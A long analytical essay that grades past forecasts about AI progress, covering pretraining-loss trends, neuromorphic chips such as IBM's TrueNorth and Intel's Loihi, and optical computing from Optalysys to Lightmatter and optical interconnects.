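*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a deliberately extreme model in which better algorithms help only while their quality, *A*, is smaller than training compute, *T*. With *T* fixed at 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 5,000 as *A* goes from 10 to 50, and reaches 10,000 when *A* is 100. It is still 10,000 when *A* is 200, because *A* now exceeds *T*.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency from models' test scores and assumes that a better algorithm adds the same amount of capability at every scale. This assumption is hard to test because developers have released too few models of similar date and very different size.

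Gundlach and colleagues infer that a limit on compute would slow progress in algorithms too, partly because researchers could not discover which ideas work at large scale. For example, the Transformer's advantage looked modest in small tests. A good counterargument in the 2026 paper is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were working at large scale. Under a tight budget they might have looked for and found algorithms that make better use of small runs. The evidence so far cannot distinguish between these explanations, since compute has grown throughout the period. If analysts are right that spending on data centres will level off from 2027, the next few years may provide a test.

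### The record in 2026

The newest evidence comes from *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its own record of this loss in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their losses with one another and base shared safety standards on this measure.

The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the right token, and 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent.

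*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which covers 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Steady growth in compute alone should produce a curve that flattens, but OpenAI's became steeper. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.093. Fivefold annual growth in compute would then cut that part by about 14 percent each year, so each year's drop would be smaller than the last. The largest known training run of 2026 was also only about twice the size of Grok 4's. Better methods or better training data are the most likely explanation for the steeper curve, though a sudden jump in the compute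 that OpenAI used could look the same. Separating the two would require knowing the training compute of all 13 models.

The test text is another reason for caution because it comes from OpenAI's own code. A model trained on more code would predict that code better without predicting other text any better.

Price data support the same conclusion. *The Price of Progress* reports that prices for running models fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Chips account for only about 1.5-fold of that, which leaves roughly 3- to 7-fold for better methods, smaller models and sellers accepting lower profits. Only part of this remainder is algorithmic efficiency in Hernandez and Brown's sense, because they measured the computation needed to train models, not to run them.

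Pachocki thinks that a wave of basic advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and that models will gain further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. That forecast is *not yet due*, but it can be checked soon. At the pace of 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier pace.

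## Brain-like chips: IBM's TrueNorth and its successors

Some engineers expected the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, to inspire both better algorithms and better chips. They built *neuromorphic* chips, whose circuits imitate neurons. Carver Mead, an American chip designer, coined the word in the late 1980s, and its meaning has since broadened. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (Mehonic, Ielmini et al., 2024) applies it to any system with properties such as pulse-based processing, low-precision numbers, or memory and computing in one place. The best-known example is IBM's TrueNorth, presented in the journal *Science* in August 2014.

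### How a neuromorphic chip works

TrueNorth has 4,096 cores. Each core contains 256 input lines, 256 artificial neurons and a 256 × 256 grid of switches, or synapses, that connect lines to neurons. A neuron keeps a running total *V*, which it updates 1,000 times a second:

$$V(t+1) = V(t) + \sum_i x_i w_i + L$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if a pulse has just arrived on line *i* and 0 if not, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that connection, and *L* is a constant "leak". When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own pulse and resets. Suppose the threshold is 10, the leak is −1, and two lines have weights of 4 and 5. A pulse on the first line takes *V* from 0 to 3. Pulses on both lines at the next step take it to 11, so the neuron fires and returns to 0. Engineers call the pulses *spikes* and a network of these neurons a spiking neural network.

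The design should save energy in two ways. Because a pulse is either present or absent, the chip only adds weights and never multiplies by them, and a line without a pulse causes almost no work. Each core also stores the weights it uses, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from main memory. By Horowitz's estimates, fetching a number from main memory takes more than a thousand times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites an estimate that the brain's grey matter also uses more energy on communication than on computation, by a factor of about 35.

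### IBM's goal and other forecasts of the time

IBM developed TrueNorth under SyNAPSE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to build a computer similar in form and function to a mammal's brain. According to IBM (2014), DARPA had contributed about $53 million since 2008. The chip had 5.4 billion transistors, one million neurons and 256 million synapses, and used 70 milliwatts. IBM said the chip could bring vision and hearing to devices "that can fit in the palm of your hand", without a Wi-Fi connection.

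HPCwire's *Brainy IBM Chip Packs One Million Neuron Punch* (2014) reported that IBM's next step was a system with a trillion synapses that would use four kilowatts. Its long-term goal was a system with ten billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt and fit into two litres. Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* gives the same numbers and compares the size to a shoebox.

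TrueNorth was already close to meeting the neuron half of this goal. Ten billion neurons would take 10,000 chips, which would use about 700 watts. But a hundred trillion synapses would take about 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts, not counting supporting electronics. The silicon would cover some 170 square metres, so fitting it into two litres would require layers 12 micrometres thick with no gaps between them. The goal was far harder than the neuron count suggested because it implied 10,000 synapses per neuron, and TrueNorth has 256.

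Others were just as hopeful. In October 2013 the phone-chip maker Qualcomm announced plans for Zeroth, a family of brain-inspired processors, and showed a robot that learned from rewards instead of programmed instructions. MIT Technology Review put neuromorphic chips on its 2014 list of ten breakthrough technologies, and the World Economic Forum included them in its list for 2015. In Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons* (2014), Steve Furber, a British computer engineer who led a rival project called SpiNNaker, said later chips of this kind could help driverless cars spot obstacles.

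Silverton Consulting's *IBM’s next generation, TrueNorth neuromorphic chip* forecast that 1,000 connected chips would approach human levels of computation by about 2028, after seven chip generations of two years each. Seven doublings would take the 1,000 chips from a billion neurons to more than the brain's 86 billion. Matching the brain's synapses would take nearly nine doublings, which would have moved the date to the early 2030s.

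### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, doubted that IBM's approach would ever overtake the fastest ordinary processors. In an email quoted in the New York Times article *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (2014), he wrote that IBM's test of detecting pedestrians and cars "won't impress anyone in computer vision". On Facebook he added that networks of pulsing neurons had never come close to the best accuracy on a task that mattered, such as ImageNet. He thought a good network needed about eight bits of precision per neuron, and a neuron that can only pulse or stay silent has to average many pulses to convey that much, which takes time. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski replied in the same article that TrueNorth was like the first transistor.

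LeCun made the same point after a talk in 2015. The blog post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015) objected that LeCun's own convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, had also gone two decades without beating a benchmark. That is a fair warning against dismissing an idea early, but it is no reason to expect that pulse-based networks would eventually succeed too.

IBM's team answered with measurements. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, adapted convolutional networks to TrueNorth and tested them on eight standard datasets, including these four:

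| Task | One TrueNorth chip | Largest TrueNorth network | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 83.4% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 55.6% | 65.5% | 65.4% |
| House numbers | 96.7% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Detecting speech in noise | 95.4% | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The largest image networks needed about eight chips, and the team simulated them because it could not yet connect that many. On CIFAR-10, a single physical chip classified 1,249 images a second using 0.2 watts, about 0.16 millijoules per image. This is impressive, but the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the team did not try ImageNet.

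The networks also used pulses only as 1-bit numbers, since every neuron started each image at zero and either fired once or did not. Their weights could only be −1, 0 or +1. Other researchers were finding at the time that conventional networks could work with numbers nearly as coarse, so the result was at least as much evidence for low precision as for imitating the brain.

Hunsberger and Eliasmith (2016), in *Training Spiking Deep Networks for Neuromorphic Hardware*, tested a network based on AlexNet on ImageNet. On a sample of 3,072 test images, the ordinary version got 54.6 percent right and the pulse-based version 51.8 percent. Losing less than three points in the conversion was a good result, but by then the best conventional networks were above 75 percent.

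Their energy estimates were less encouraging. They assumed that on a neuromorphic chip each pulse crossing a synapse costs as much energy as 0.08 FLOP on ordinary hardware, and each update of a neuron as much as 0.25. Their CIFAR-10 network had to look at each image for 0.2 seconds, which gives

$$(0.08 \times 2.69 \times 10^{9} + 0.25 \times 4.95 \times 10^{7}) \times 0.2 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{7}$$

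The ordinary network needed about 3.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP-equivalents per image, and the pulse-based version needed more. Showing each image for 0.08 seconds gave the pulse-based version a 1.6-fold advantage instead. On ImageNet its advantage was between 1.4- and 3.5-fold, depending on how much accuracy was sacrificed. Conventional accelerators then improved by far more than that within a few years.

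Pulse-based networks have since become much more accurate. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the ImageNet accuracy of those based on the Transformer rose from 74.8 percent for the first, Spikformer, to more than 80 percent. The survey *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports more than 85 percent for the best pulse-based networks. Spikformer matched the accuracy of a 2015 conventional network about seven years later, and the best conventional networks passed 90 percent in 2021. The survey also reports that one design cut the energy used for arithmetic about 87-fold, but that figure excludes the energy used to move data, which is usually greater.

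LeCun was right about accuracy at the time, and the gap in image recognition has since narrowed but not closed. Meanwhile, most of the field moved on to language models. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the methods behind the image results are hard to extend to language models.

### Aimone's case for neural algorithms

James Aimone, a neuroscientist at Sandia National Laboratories, made a broader forecast in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017). He expected transistors to shrink for perhaps two or three more generations. He asked whether brain-inspired computing would be a one-off gain in efficiency or could keep improving, as transistors had. Only continued improvement would justify moving a trillion-dollar industry to brain-inspired designs.

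He argued for the second. Better chips had given neuroscientists better sensors and more computing power, so they could record from more neurons at once. Their findings would suggest new algorithms, which would help them analyze more brain data, and so on. He expected a series of algorithms, each building on the last. Deep learning would come first, followed by networks that handle time, then networks that use expectations to interpret their input, and later ones modelled on memory, decision-making and the brain's own development.

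Aimone acknowledged that no unit measured progress in intelligence the way transistor count did for chips. He suggested measuring how little training data an algorithm needs, but doubted that this would work for every kind of algorithm. He also pointed out that the neuroscience behind deep learning dated from the 1940s to the 1960s, and that decades of research on the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, had contributed almost nothing to computing.

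Aimone's main claim was partly right. Neural algorithms kept improving exponentially, and by the best-known estimate, efficiency in language models has been doubling in well under a year. But hardly any of the gain came from new knowledge of the brain. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and it dropped the feedback loops that he thought would grow in importance. Developers also went the opposite way on data, training on ever larger amounts of text. He was wrong to write that standard deep networks were arguably already making only marginal advances. Chip makers have since introduced four nodes, not two or three, though the last brought small gains.

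### Loihi, Hala Point and NorthPole

Intel announced its own pulse-based research chip, Loihi, in 2017 and a second version in 2021. Loihi 2 holds up to a million neurons, as many as TrueNorth, on about a fourteenth of the area. In April 2024 Intel installed 1,152 of them at Sandia in a machine called Hala Point, which it described as the world's largest neuromorphic system.

| | TrueNorth chip, 2014 | IBM's goal | Hala Point, 2024 |
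|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 million | 10 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Synapses | 256 million | 100 trillion | 128 billion |
| Power | 0.07 W | 1,000 W | up to 2,600 W |
| Synapses per watt | 3.7 billion | 100 billion | 49 million |

Hala Point has about a ninth of the neurons that IBM wanted and one eight-hundredth of the synapses, and it can use more than twice the power. The last row is unfair to Intel because it compares a whole machine at full load with a single chip, and because Loihi's synapses can store more precise weights and change them as the chip learns. Even so, the machine is about 2,000 times short of IBM's goal for synapses per watt. IBM set no date for that goal, so as a forecast it is *too vague to grade*, but the company stopped pursuing it. Katti and colleagues report that TrueNorth has reached the end of its life. Silverton Consulting's forecast for 2028 is *not yet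 due* and will almost certainly fail.

Qualcomm's Zeroth changed even faster. By 2015 the company was using the name for software that ran ordinary neural networks on its phone processors, and the pulse-based chip never reached the market. The forecasts of what such chips would do for users were much more accurate. Phones now recognize faces and speech without an internet connection, and driverless cars detect obstacles, but they use conventional accelerators.

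In 2023 the IBM team that had designed TrueNorth published a successor, NorthPole, also in Science. The chip has 256 cores with 224 megabytes of memory spread among them and calculates with 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers. On a standard image network it processed 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU made at a comparable node. The designers kept TrueNorth's low precision and its placement of memory beside the computing circuits, but they got their best result after dropping pulses, the feature that most resembled the brain. NorthPole has no separate main memory, so a network has to fit on the chips. In 2024 IBM needed 16 NorthPole cards to run a language model with 3 billion weights, which was small by then.

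IBM's other line of research produced HERMES, a 2023 chip that stores weights as the electrical resistance of a material and multiplies inside the memory. Katti and colleagues list variation between its memory cells among the main obstacles.

### What blocked wider use

The hardest problem was training. Backpropagation, the standard method, works out how much a small change in each weight would change the final error. A pulsing neuron makes this impossible in its plain form, because a small change in its input usually does nothing at all, and at the threshold it suddenly switches the output from 0 to 1. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and infinite at one point. Researchers found two ways around this. Hunsberger and Eliasmith trained a smooth network and then converted it. Esser and colleagues pretended during training that the slope was a small triangle around the threshold:

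$$\text{slope} \approx \max(0,\ 1 - |r|)$$

where *r* is the neuron's input relative to the threshold. Both methods work, but both need ordinary GPUs, and IBM's team trained its TrueNorth networks on them. A developer who had trained a network on a GPU could run it there too, without converting anything.

TrueNorth's circuits also let each neuron send pulses to only one core, so designers had to copy neurons to reach several. *Understanding the Design of IBM Neurosynaptic System and Its Tradeoffs* describes how users made up for the coarse weights by running several copies of a network and averaging them, which could use much more energy. In an IBM test on handwritten digits, one copy was 92.7 percent accurate and used 0.27 microjoules per image, while 64 copies were 99.4 percent accurate and used 108. The team had fixed the chip's specification in 2011, a year before AlexNet, so it could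 not have designed the chip around the networks that later proved important.

GPU software widened the gap, since every new method came with code for Nvidia's chips. Accelerators also took over the most useful ideas, including low precision, skipped zeros and more memory near the arithmetic. Katti and colleagues compare the chips on paper:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Power | Trillion operations per second per watt |
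|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 33.9 | 2.26 W | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 4.6 | 0.72 W | 6.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,958 | 700 W | 5.65 |

Loihi 2 is less than three times as efficient as the H100, or about five times if we drop the H100 figure's assumption that half the weights are zero. Nvidia's newer B200 gets about 20 in the last column, though for less precise 4-bit numbers. The B200's peak speed of 20,000 trillion operations a second matches Intel's figure for the whole of Hala Point. Peak figures make GPUs look better than they are in practice, but a buyer would want a much bigger advantage before rewriting all their software.

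### The case for low-power devices

Most supporters now make a narrower claim. Mehonic and colleagues treat data centres' energy use and running AI on a few milliwatts as separate problems that may need different solutions. Katti and colleagues think data centres are unlikely to combine neuromorphic chips with GPUs in the near term. They think the chips are most promising for robots, sensors and other small devices that have to react immediately, and cite an insect-sized drone that Loihi steers using vision.

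Pulses have an advantage when the input barely changes. A conventional network that watches a video usually recalculates everything for each frame. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks*, show that a converted network can carry its state over from one frame to the next and calculate only the difference. Many earlier conversions used neurons without a leak, whose output is an average of all pulses so far. After 1,000 steps, a new pulse moves that average by only a thousandth, so the network barely responds to new input and has to be reset. With a leak, each new pulse always counts for the same share, so the network keeps following the input. On three kinds of continuous data, their networks generally gave the best accuracy for a given number of time steps. The method still starts with a network trained in the ordinary way.

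Companies are selling chips for such uses. BrainChip has announced production shipments of its AKD1500 processor, and the Dutch company Innatera (2026) put evaluation hardware on sale in November. *Heterogeneous Computing in Space* (Tapson, 2026) makes BrainChip's case for using its chips in spacecraft, where nobody can add power or make repairs. The German company Sparxity, which sells racks of SpiNNaker2 chips, is targeting larger systems. *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has built 70,000 chips and has 30 customers. By the peak speeds in the table, those chips together match about 80 H100s.

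The supporters' newest dated forecast is about the problem their chips are meant to solve. Katti and colleagues cite a projection by the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an American industry consortium, that the energy the world uses to move bits will reach 10<sup>20</sup> joules a year by around 2035 and approach the world's entire energy production a decade later. That forecast is *not yet due*, but 10<sup>20</sup> joules is nearly all the electricity the world generates today. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules in 2024. Even if all of that went to moving bits, their consumption would have to grow more than sixtyfold in 11 years to reach the projected level.

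## Optical computing: the promise of exascale machines by 2020

Light carries most long-distance data because it can travel tens of kilometres through glass fibre before it needs boosting, while a fast electrical signal in copper fades within metres. In the 2010s, some engineers expected computers to use light for arithmetic as well.

### How light does arithmetic

When two light beams overlap, their waves add. The light gets brighter where the waves are in step and dimmer where they are out of step. A beam's amplitude, the height of its wave, can represent a number, so overlapping two beams can add two numbers.

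A lens can compute the Fourier transform of a whole picture at once. Engineers use this transform to match patterns and to simulate airflow. When a laser shines through a small transparent display showing the picture, fine stripes bend the light by a large angle and broad stripes by a small one. The lens gathers all the light travelling at one angle into one spot, so each spot shows how strongly the picture contains stripes of one spacing and direction. These strengths make up the Fourier transform. A computer needs roughly 5*N* log<sub>2</sub> *N* FLOP to calculate it for *N* points, or about 100 million FLOP for a million points. The lens uses no energy and finishes as soon as the light has crossed it.

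Neural networks mostly need matrix multiplication, and for that engineers can use interferometers. An interferometer on a chip splits a beam between two channels, delays the light in one of them with a tiny heater, and recombines the two. The delay θ sets how much light leaves by each exit. At one exit the amplitude is the original times sin(θ/2), so a delay of 60 degrees halves it. A mesh of interferometers can multiply by any matrix *M*, because every matrix splits into three simpler ones:

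$$M = U \Sigma V^\dagger$$

*U* and *V*<sup>†</sup> mix the channels without losing light, and Σ dims each channel by its own amount. With *N* channels, each mixing step needs *N*(*N* − 1)/2 interferometers and the dimming step needs *N*, for a total of *N*<sup>2</sup>, or one per weight.

### The costs of conversion, noise and memory

The rest of the computer is electrical and digital. An optical processor has to turn each input into a voltage, use the voltage to set a beam, measure the light that comes out and turn the measurement back into bits. A matrix with *N* rows and columns needs *N* conversions on the way in and *N* on the way out, for *N*<sup>2</sup> multiplications. If one conversion takes energy *E*, each multiplication costs at least

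$$\frac{2N \times E}{N^2} = \frac{2E}{N}$$

If *E* were 5 picojoules, a 4 × 4 grid would use 2.5 picojoules per multiplication, more than double Horowitz's estimate of 1.1 for an electronic 16-bit multiplier. A 128 × 128 grid would use 0.08 picojoules. Optical processors therefore have to be large to be worth building, but large ones are hard to build. An interferometer is about 100 micrometres long, while transistors sit about 50 nanometres apart. *All-optical temporal integration mediated by subwavelength heat antennas* (2025) reports that the size of the parts and the light they lose have made it hard to build grids larger than 64 × 64.

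Higher precision also requires more light. A count of *n* photons fluctuates by about √*n*, a relative error of 1/√*n*, so each extra bit requires four times as many photons. Distinguishing 16 levels (4 bits) takes roughly 256 photons, and distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes roughly 65,000.

Nobody has a practical optical memory, so a neural network's weights stay in electronic memory, and fetching them takes as much energy as it does in any other computer.

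### Optalysys and the desktop exascale machine

In August 2014 Optalysys, a British company that used the lens method, announced a desktop optical computer for simulating airflow and weather. OPLI's *Light-speed computing now only months away* (2014) reports that the company planned to show a prototype of 340 gigaflop/s (340 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s) in January 2015 and launch a 9-petaflop/s machine in 2017, which would reach 17.1 exaflop/s by 2020. The 500 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list together score only slightly more. The forecast cost of running an exascale machine was £2,100 a year, which at British prices of the time bought about 2 kilowatts around the clock, a ten-thousandth of the power Frontier later needed.

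Press reports gave conflicting speeds for Optalysys's optical processors. Laser Focus World's *Start-up Optalysys aims to demo gigaFLOPS-scale optical processor in January 2015* (2014) opens with a prototype of 1.32 gigaflop/s that would reach 340 gigaflop/s by 2020. It later quotes the company's founder, Nick New, giving 1.32 *peta*flop/s as the starting speed of a separate data-analysis product and 17.1 exaflop/s as the 2020 target. The writer had apparently confused the prototype with this product, which was a million times faster, and the article's opening understated the 2020 target by a factor of about 50 million. Engadget's *Desktop-sized laser supercomputers could be coming by 2020* (2014) gave the prototype's speed as 346 gigaflop/s and explained exaflops as quadrillions of calculations per second, when they are quintillions. *Is This the Exascale Breakthrough We've Been Waiting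 For?* (Trader, 2014) has the correct speeds.

The prototype arrived three months late. insideHPC's *Optalysys Develops Prototype Optical Processing System* (2015) reported that it worked without lenses, had the footprint of a desktop computer and ran at the equivalent of 320 gigaflop/s, meaning that an ordinary computer would need that many FLOP/s to match it. That is a fifth of the peak speed of one of AlexNet's graphics cards. By the formula above, a million-pixel display that showed 3,200 patterns a second would have the same rating, and the machine promised for 2020 would need 53 million such displays. Faster displays could have closed only part of the gap, since liquid crystals turn slowly. Optalysys nevertheless repeated its targets for 2017 and 2020. To meet the 2020 target, it would have had to double the prototype's speed about every two and a half months.

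The prototype forecast was *right*, and the forecasts for 2017 and 2020 were *wrong*. The 2014 announcement contained no claim about AI, so that entry is "none".

Optalysys later turned to AI. *Optalysys Claims AI Breakthrough Using Optical Processing Technology* (Feldman, 2018) reports that the company ran a convolutional network on its optical hardware and recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with "over 70%" accuracy. Ordinary convolutional networks had passed 99 percent on MNIST in the 1990s. The company said its system was several orders of magnitude faster than electronic hardware, but that speed is not worth much at such low accuracy.

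In January 2026 Optalysys (2026) announced £23 million in new funding to bring its photonic chips to market. One of their main intended uses is fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them and relies heavily on Fourier-like transforms. The company already sells servers for this work, but they use its technology "in digital form", without light.

### The vowel-recognition chip of 2017

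*Deep learning with coherent nanophotonic circuits* (Shen, Harris and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known test of the interferometer approach. The group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a silicon chip with 56 interferometers to tell four spoken vowels apart. They had 360 recordings from 90 people, with each recording reduced to four numbers. They used half of the recordings to train a small two-layer network on an ordinary computer, then set the chip's heaters to match the trained weights.

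Light passed through the chip four times for each vowel, because the chip had room for only half of a layer's matrix at once. A neural network must apply a simple non-linear function between its layers, or they would be equivalent to a single matrix. Light beams pass through one another unchanged, so this step needs a special material. The researchers measured the light, simulated the material's effect on a computer and sent the result back in as new light.

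The optical chip got 138 of the 180 test vowels right (76.7 percent), and a 64-bit computer running the same network got 165 (91.7 percent). The researchers called the accuracy comparable, but the chip made 42 mistakes to the computer's 15, and this was the best of three runs. The main cause was low precision. Each output was off by about 2.2 percent, equivalent to between five and six bits, and the heaters warmed their neighbours. The researchers calculated that the network would reach 90 percent if the whole mesh were as accurate as its individual interferometers, which is plausible given the network's score on the computer.

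Their forecast was much bolder than the experiment. A preprint that Shen and colleagues posted in October 2016 promised at least 100 times the speed of the best electronics and 1,000 times the power efficiency. The journal version softened the summary to an improvement "in principle" but kept the estimates in the text. For *m* layers of *N* neurons, with detectors that read the light 10<sup>11</sup> times a second, the speed would be

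$$R = 2m \times N^2 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

and the power about *N* milliwatts. A single layer of 1,000 neurons would thus perform 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s on one watt. An Nvidia H100 would need to be 200 times faster and use 700 times less power to match it.

The estimate included little besides the power needed for the light. It assumed that a future material would hold the weights without power, but the heaters in the experiment used about 10 milliwatts each, so a mesh with a million of them would have drawn at least 10 kilowatts. At the researchers' figure of 100 interferometers per centimetre, 1,000 in a row would be 10 centimetres long, about three times the length of the largest chip that a printing machine can expose at once. The researchers did point out that moving data used much of the power in existing systems and that this problem remained unsolved.

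The researchers also underestimated the efficiency of electronics. They assumed the best GPU used 100 picojoules per FLOP and treated 1 picojoule as an ideal that no machine could yet reach. Nvidia's P100, already on sale, used about 14 picojoules per 16-bit operation, and the H100, released in 2022, used about 0.7. They gave no date for their forecast, so it is *too vague to grade*, but the companies that grew out of the work provide a practical test.

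### Optical processors in 2025 and 2026

Nicholas Harris co-founded Lightmatter, and Yichen Shen co-founded Lightelligence. In 2018, Feldman listed both companies among the start-ups that promised huge gains in speed and energy efficiency over ordinary machine learning hardware. Both companies described their processors in *Nature* in April 2025.

Lightmatter built the first optical processor to run full-size networks such as BERT without retraining them. According to the company's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), no earlier photonic chip had been precise enough for practical AI. The processor has four 128 × 128 grids and performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. Each block of its 16-bit numbers shares a scale factor, which lets a less precise optical grid cover a wide range of values.

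That works out at 1.2 picojoules per operation, slightly more than the "ideal" electronics that the 2017 design was supposed to beat a thousandfold. The true figure may be half that, because it is unclear whether Lightmatter counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation or as two, as Nvidia does. The processor's four grids of 128 × 128 hold 65,536 weights, so its speed fits a billion steps a second if Lightmatter counts them as one, and half a billion if it counts them as two. If it counts them as one, the processor is about as efficient as an H100, whose 700 watts also power its main memory, and less efficient than a B200. The H100 is still at least seven times as fast.

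This processor also lacks optical memory, so it has to reload its grids well over a thousand times to pass one input through the smaller version of BERT, which has about 110 million weights. According to the magazine Physics World, each grid measures 14 by 25 millimetres, more than two-fifths of the area of an H100. The team thinks it could fit a 512 × 512 grid on a single chip.

Lightelligence designed its PACE processor for fast response. It has a 64 × 64 grid and returns an answer in 3 billionths of a second, with an average precision of 7.61 bits, according to the review *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*. Lightelligence replaced Shen's original scheme, which depends on keeping light waves exactly in step, with one that is easier to calibrate and less sensitive to temperature. The review reports that PACE solved Ising problems, in which a program sets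 many interacting switches so that as few as possible conflict, about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs. These problems suit PACE because each answer feeds into the next step, so response time matters more than the total amount of arithmetic. Random noise also helps the search escape poor solutions, and the designers deliberately added some.

Few popular AI systems have that structure. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026) describes another optical design. It lists LSTMs, which the Transformer replaced, among the networks that would gain most from the design's low latency.

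Other groups are building larger grids. Hamerly's *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* describes a 256 × 256 design from the start-up Opticore that takes in new numbers 20 billion times a second. In 2025, Lightelligence released *PACE 2*, a plug-in card with a 128 × 128 grid.

| Processor | Year | Optical grid | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 2017 | 4 × 4 | 5–6 bits |
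| PACE | 2025 | 64 × 64 | 7.6 bits |
| PACE 2 | 2025 | 128 × 128 | 8 bits |
| Opticore | 2026 | 256 × 256 | up to 7 bits |

Each side of the grids grew 64-fold in nine years, while precision improved by about two bits. Eight bits would have been too few for most computing in 2017, but AI chips have since moved to 8- and 4-bit numbers, which helps electronic designs at least as much as optical ones.

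Neither company's processor has displaced GPUs in AI data centres. Lightmatter wrote in the foreword to its 2025 announcement that the problem to solve now was connecting millions of chips, and that it was "fully committed" to that instead.

### Light for moving data

In August 2015 a workshop in Washington, sponsored by the US Department of Energy, considered how light could be used in exascale computers. Bergman, Shalf and Hausken (2016) summarized its conclusions in *Optical Interconnects and Extreme Computing*, published the year before the vowel chip. They expected light to carry data between chips and perhaps to switch it from one route to another, while electronics would still do the arithmetic.

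Light is physically better suited to moving data than to computing with it. Beams hardly affect one another, so one fibre can carry a separate stream of data on each of many colours. For the same reason, light is bad at arithmetic that needs one signal to control another. A link also has to convert data only at its two ends, however far the data travel, whereas an optical processor has to convert them for every matrix.

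Bergman and colleagues were careful about the obstacles. They allowed $30 million for the network of a $200 million machine, and assumed up to 1.5 million optical links of 400 gigabits a second:

$$\frac{\$30 \text{ million}}{1.5 \text{ million} \times 400} = \$0.05 \text{ per gigabit per second}$$

Optical links cost about $1 per gigabit per second at the time. A power budget of 2 megawatts for these links would allow at most 3.3 picojoules per bit, against about 35 in the systems of the day. The forecasters thought the supercomputer market was too small to bring prices down and that data centres would have to do it. They expected suppliers to reach a few picojoules per bit by 2023 and a few tenths of a picojoule by 2030. The converters between electrical and optical signals would have to move from the edge of the circuit board to beside the processor.

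Bergman and colleagues said switching might be "the real gem". An electronic switch reads each packet of data and sends it on, which uses a lot of power. An optical switch can steer a beam from one fibre to another, but it can't store data while it changes position. They therefore expected a mix of optical switches for long-lasting connections and electronic switches for individual packets.

Google built much the same thing. Its Palomar switches steer light with tiny mirrors, have 136 inputs and 136 outputs, and carry live traffic in its data centres. Nexithon Technologies' *PsiQuantum Built a Quantum Computer. Its First Product Is a Data-Center Switch* (2026) repeats Google's figures of five times the network speed and capacity, 30 percent lower capital cost and 41 percent less power. Some of these gains came from new network software. Google also uses optical switches to connect the racks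 in its TPU clusters. Its engineers reported in 2023 that the switches and their optics made up less than 5 percent of a cluster's cost.

The main forecast was *right*, including the prediction that data centres would create the market, but some details were wrong. Frontier reached an exaflop/s with about 38,000 network connections of 200 gigabits a second. This was far fewer than the 100,000 to one million that Bergman and colleagues assumed, so it did not need links at five cents. Their energy forecast for 2023 was *partly right*. According to Nvidia's 2025 figures, an optical port built into the switch package uses about 9 watts for 1.6 terabits a second, or 5.6 picojoules per bit, compared with 30 watts for a plug-in module. The forecast for 2030 is *not yet due*.

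The 2016 article made no claim about AI. In a 2018 talk covered by the trade site The Next Platform, Keren Bergman argued that new interconnects would be central to AI training systems as well as exascale machines. That was right, since training uses so many chips that the links between them often limit its speed.

Several companies that began with optical arithmetic have since moved to communication. Lightmatter showed its optical link, Passage, in 2022 and was worth $4.4 billion by 2024, according to its *Building What Comes Next*. In October 2026 it presented a switch and an AI server with Passage built in (Lightmatter, 2026). Salience Labs researchers contributed to the optical matrix processor described in *A large scale photonic matrix processor enabled by charge accumulation* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Bente and colleagues, 2022). The company now offers an optical switch for AI systems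 (Morgan, 2026, *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch*).

Investors have followed. Lumilens launched with $900 million (SiliconANGLE, *Optical networking startup Lumilens launches with $900M in funding*, 2026), more than 20 times what Optalysys raised in January.

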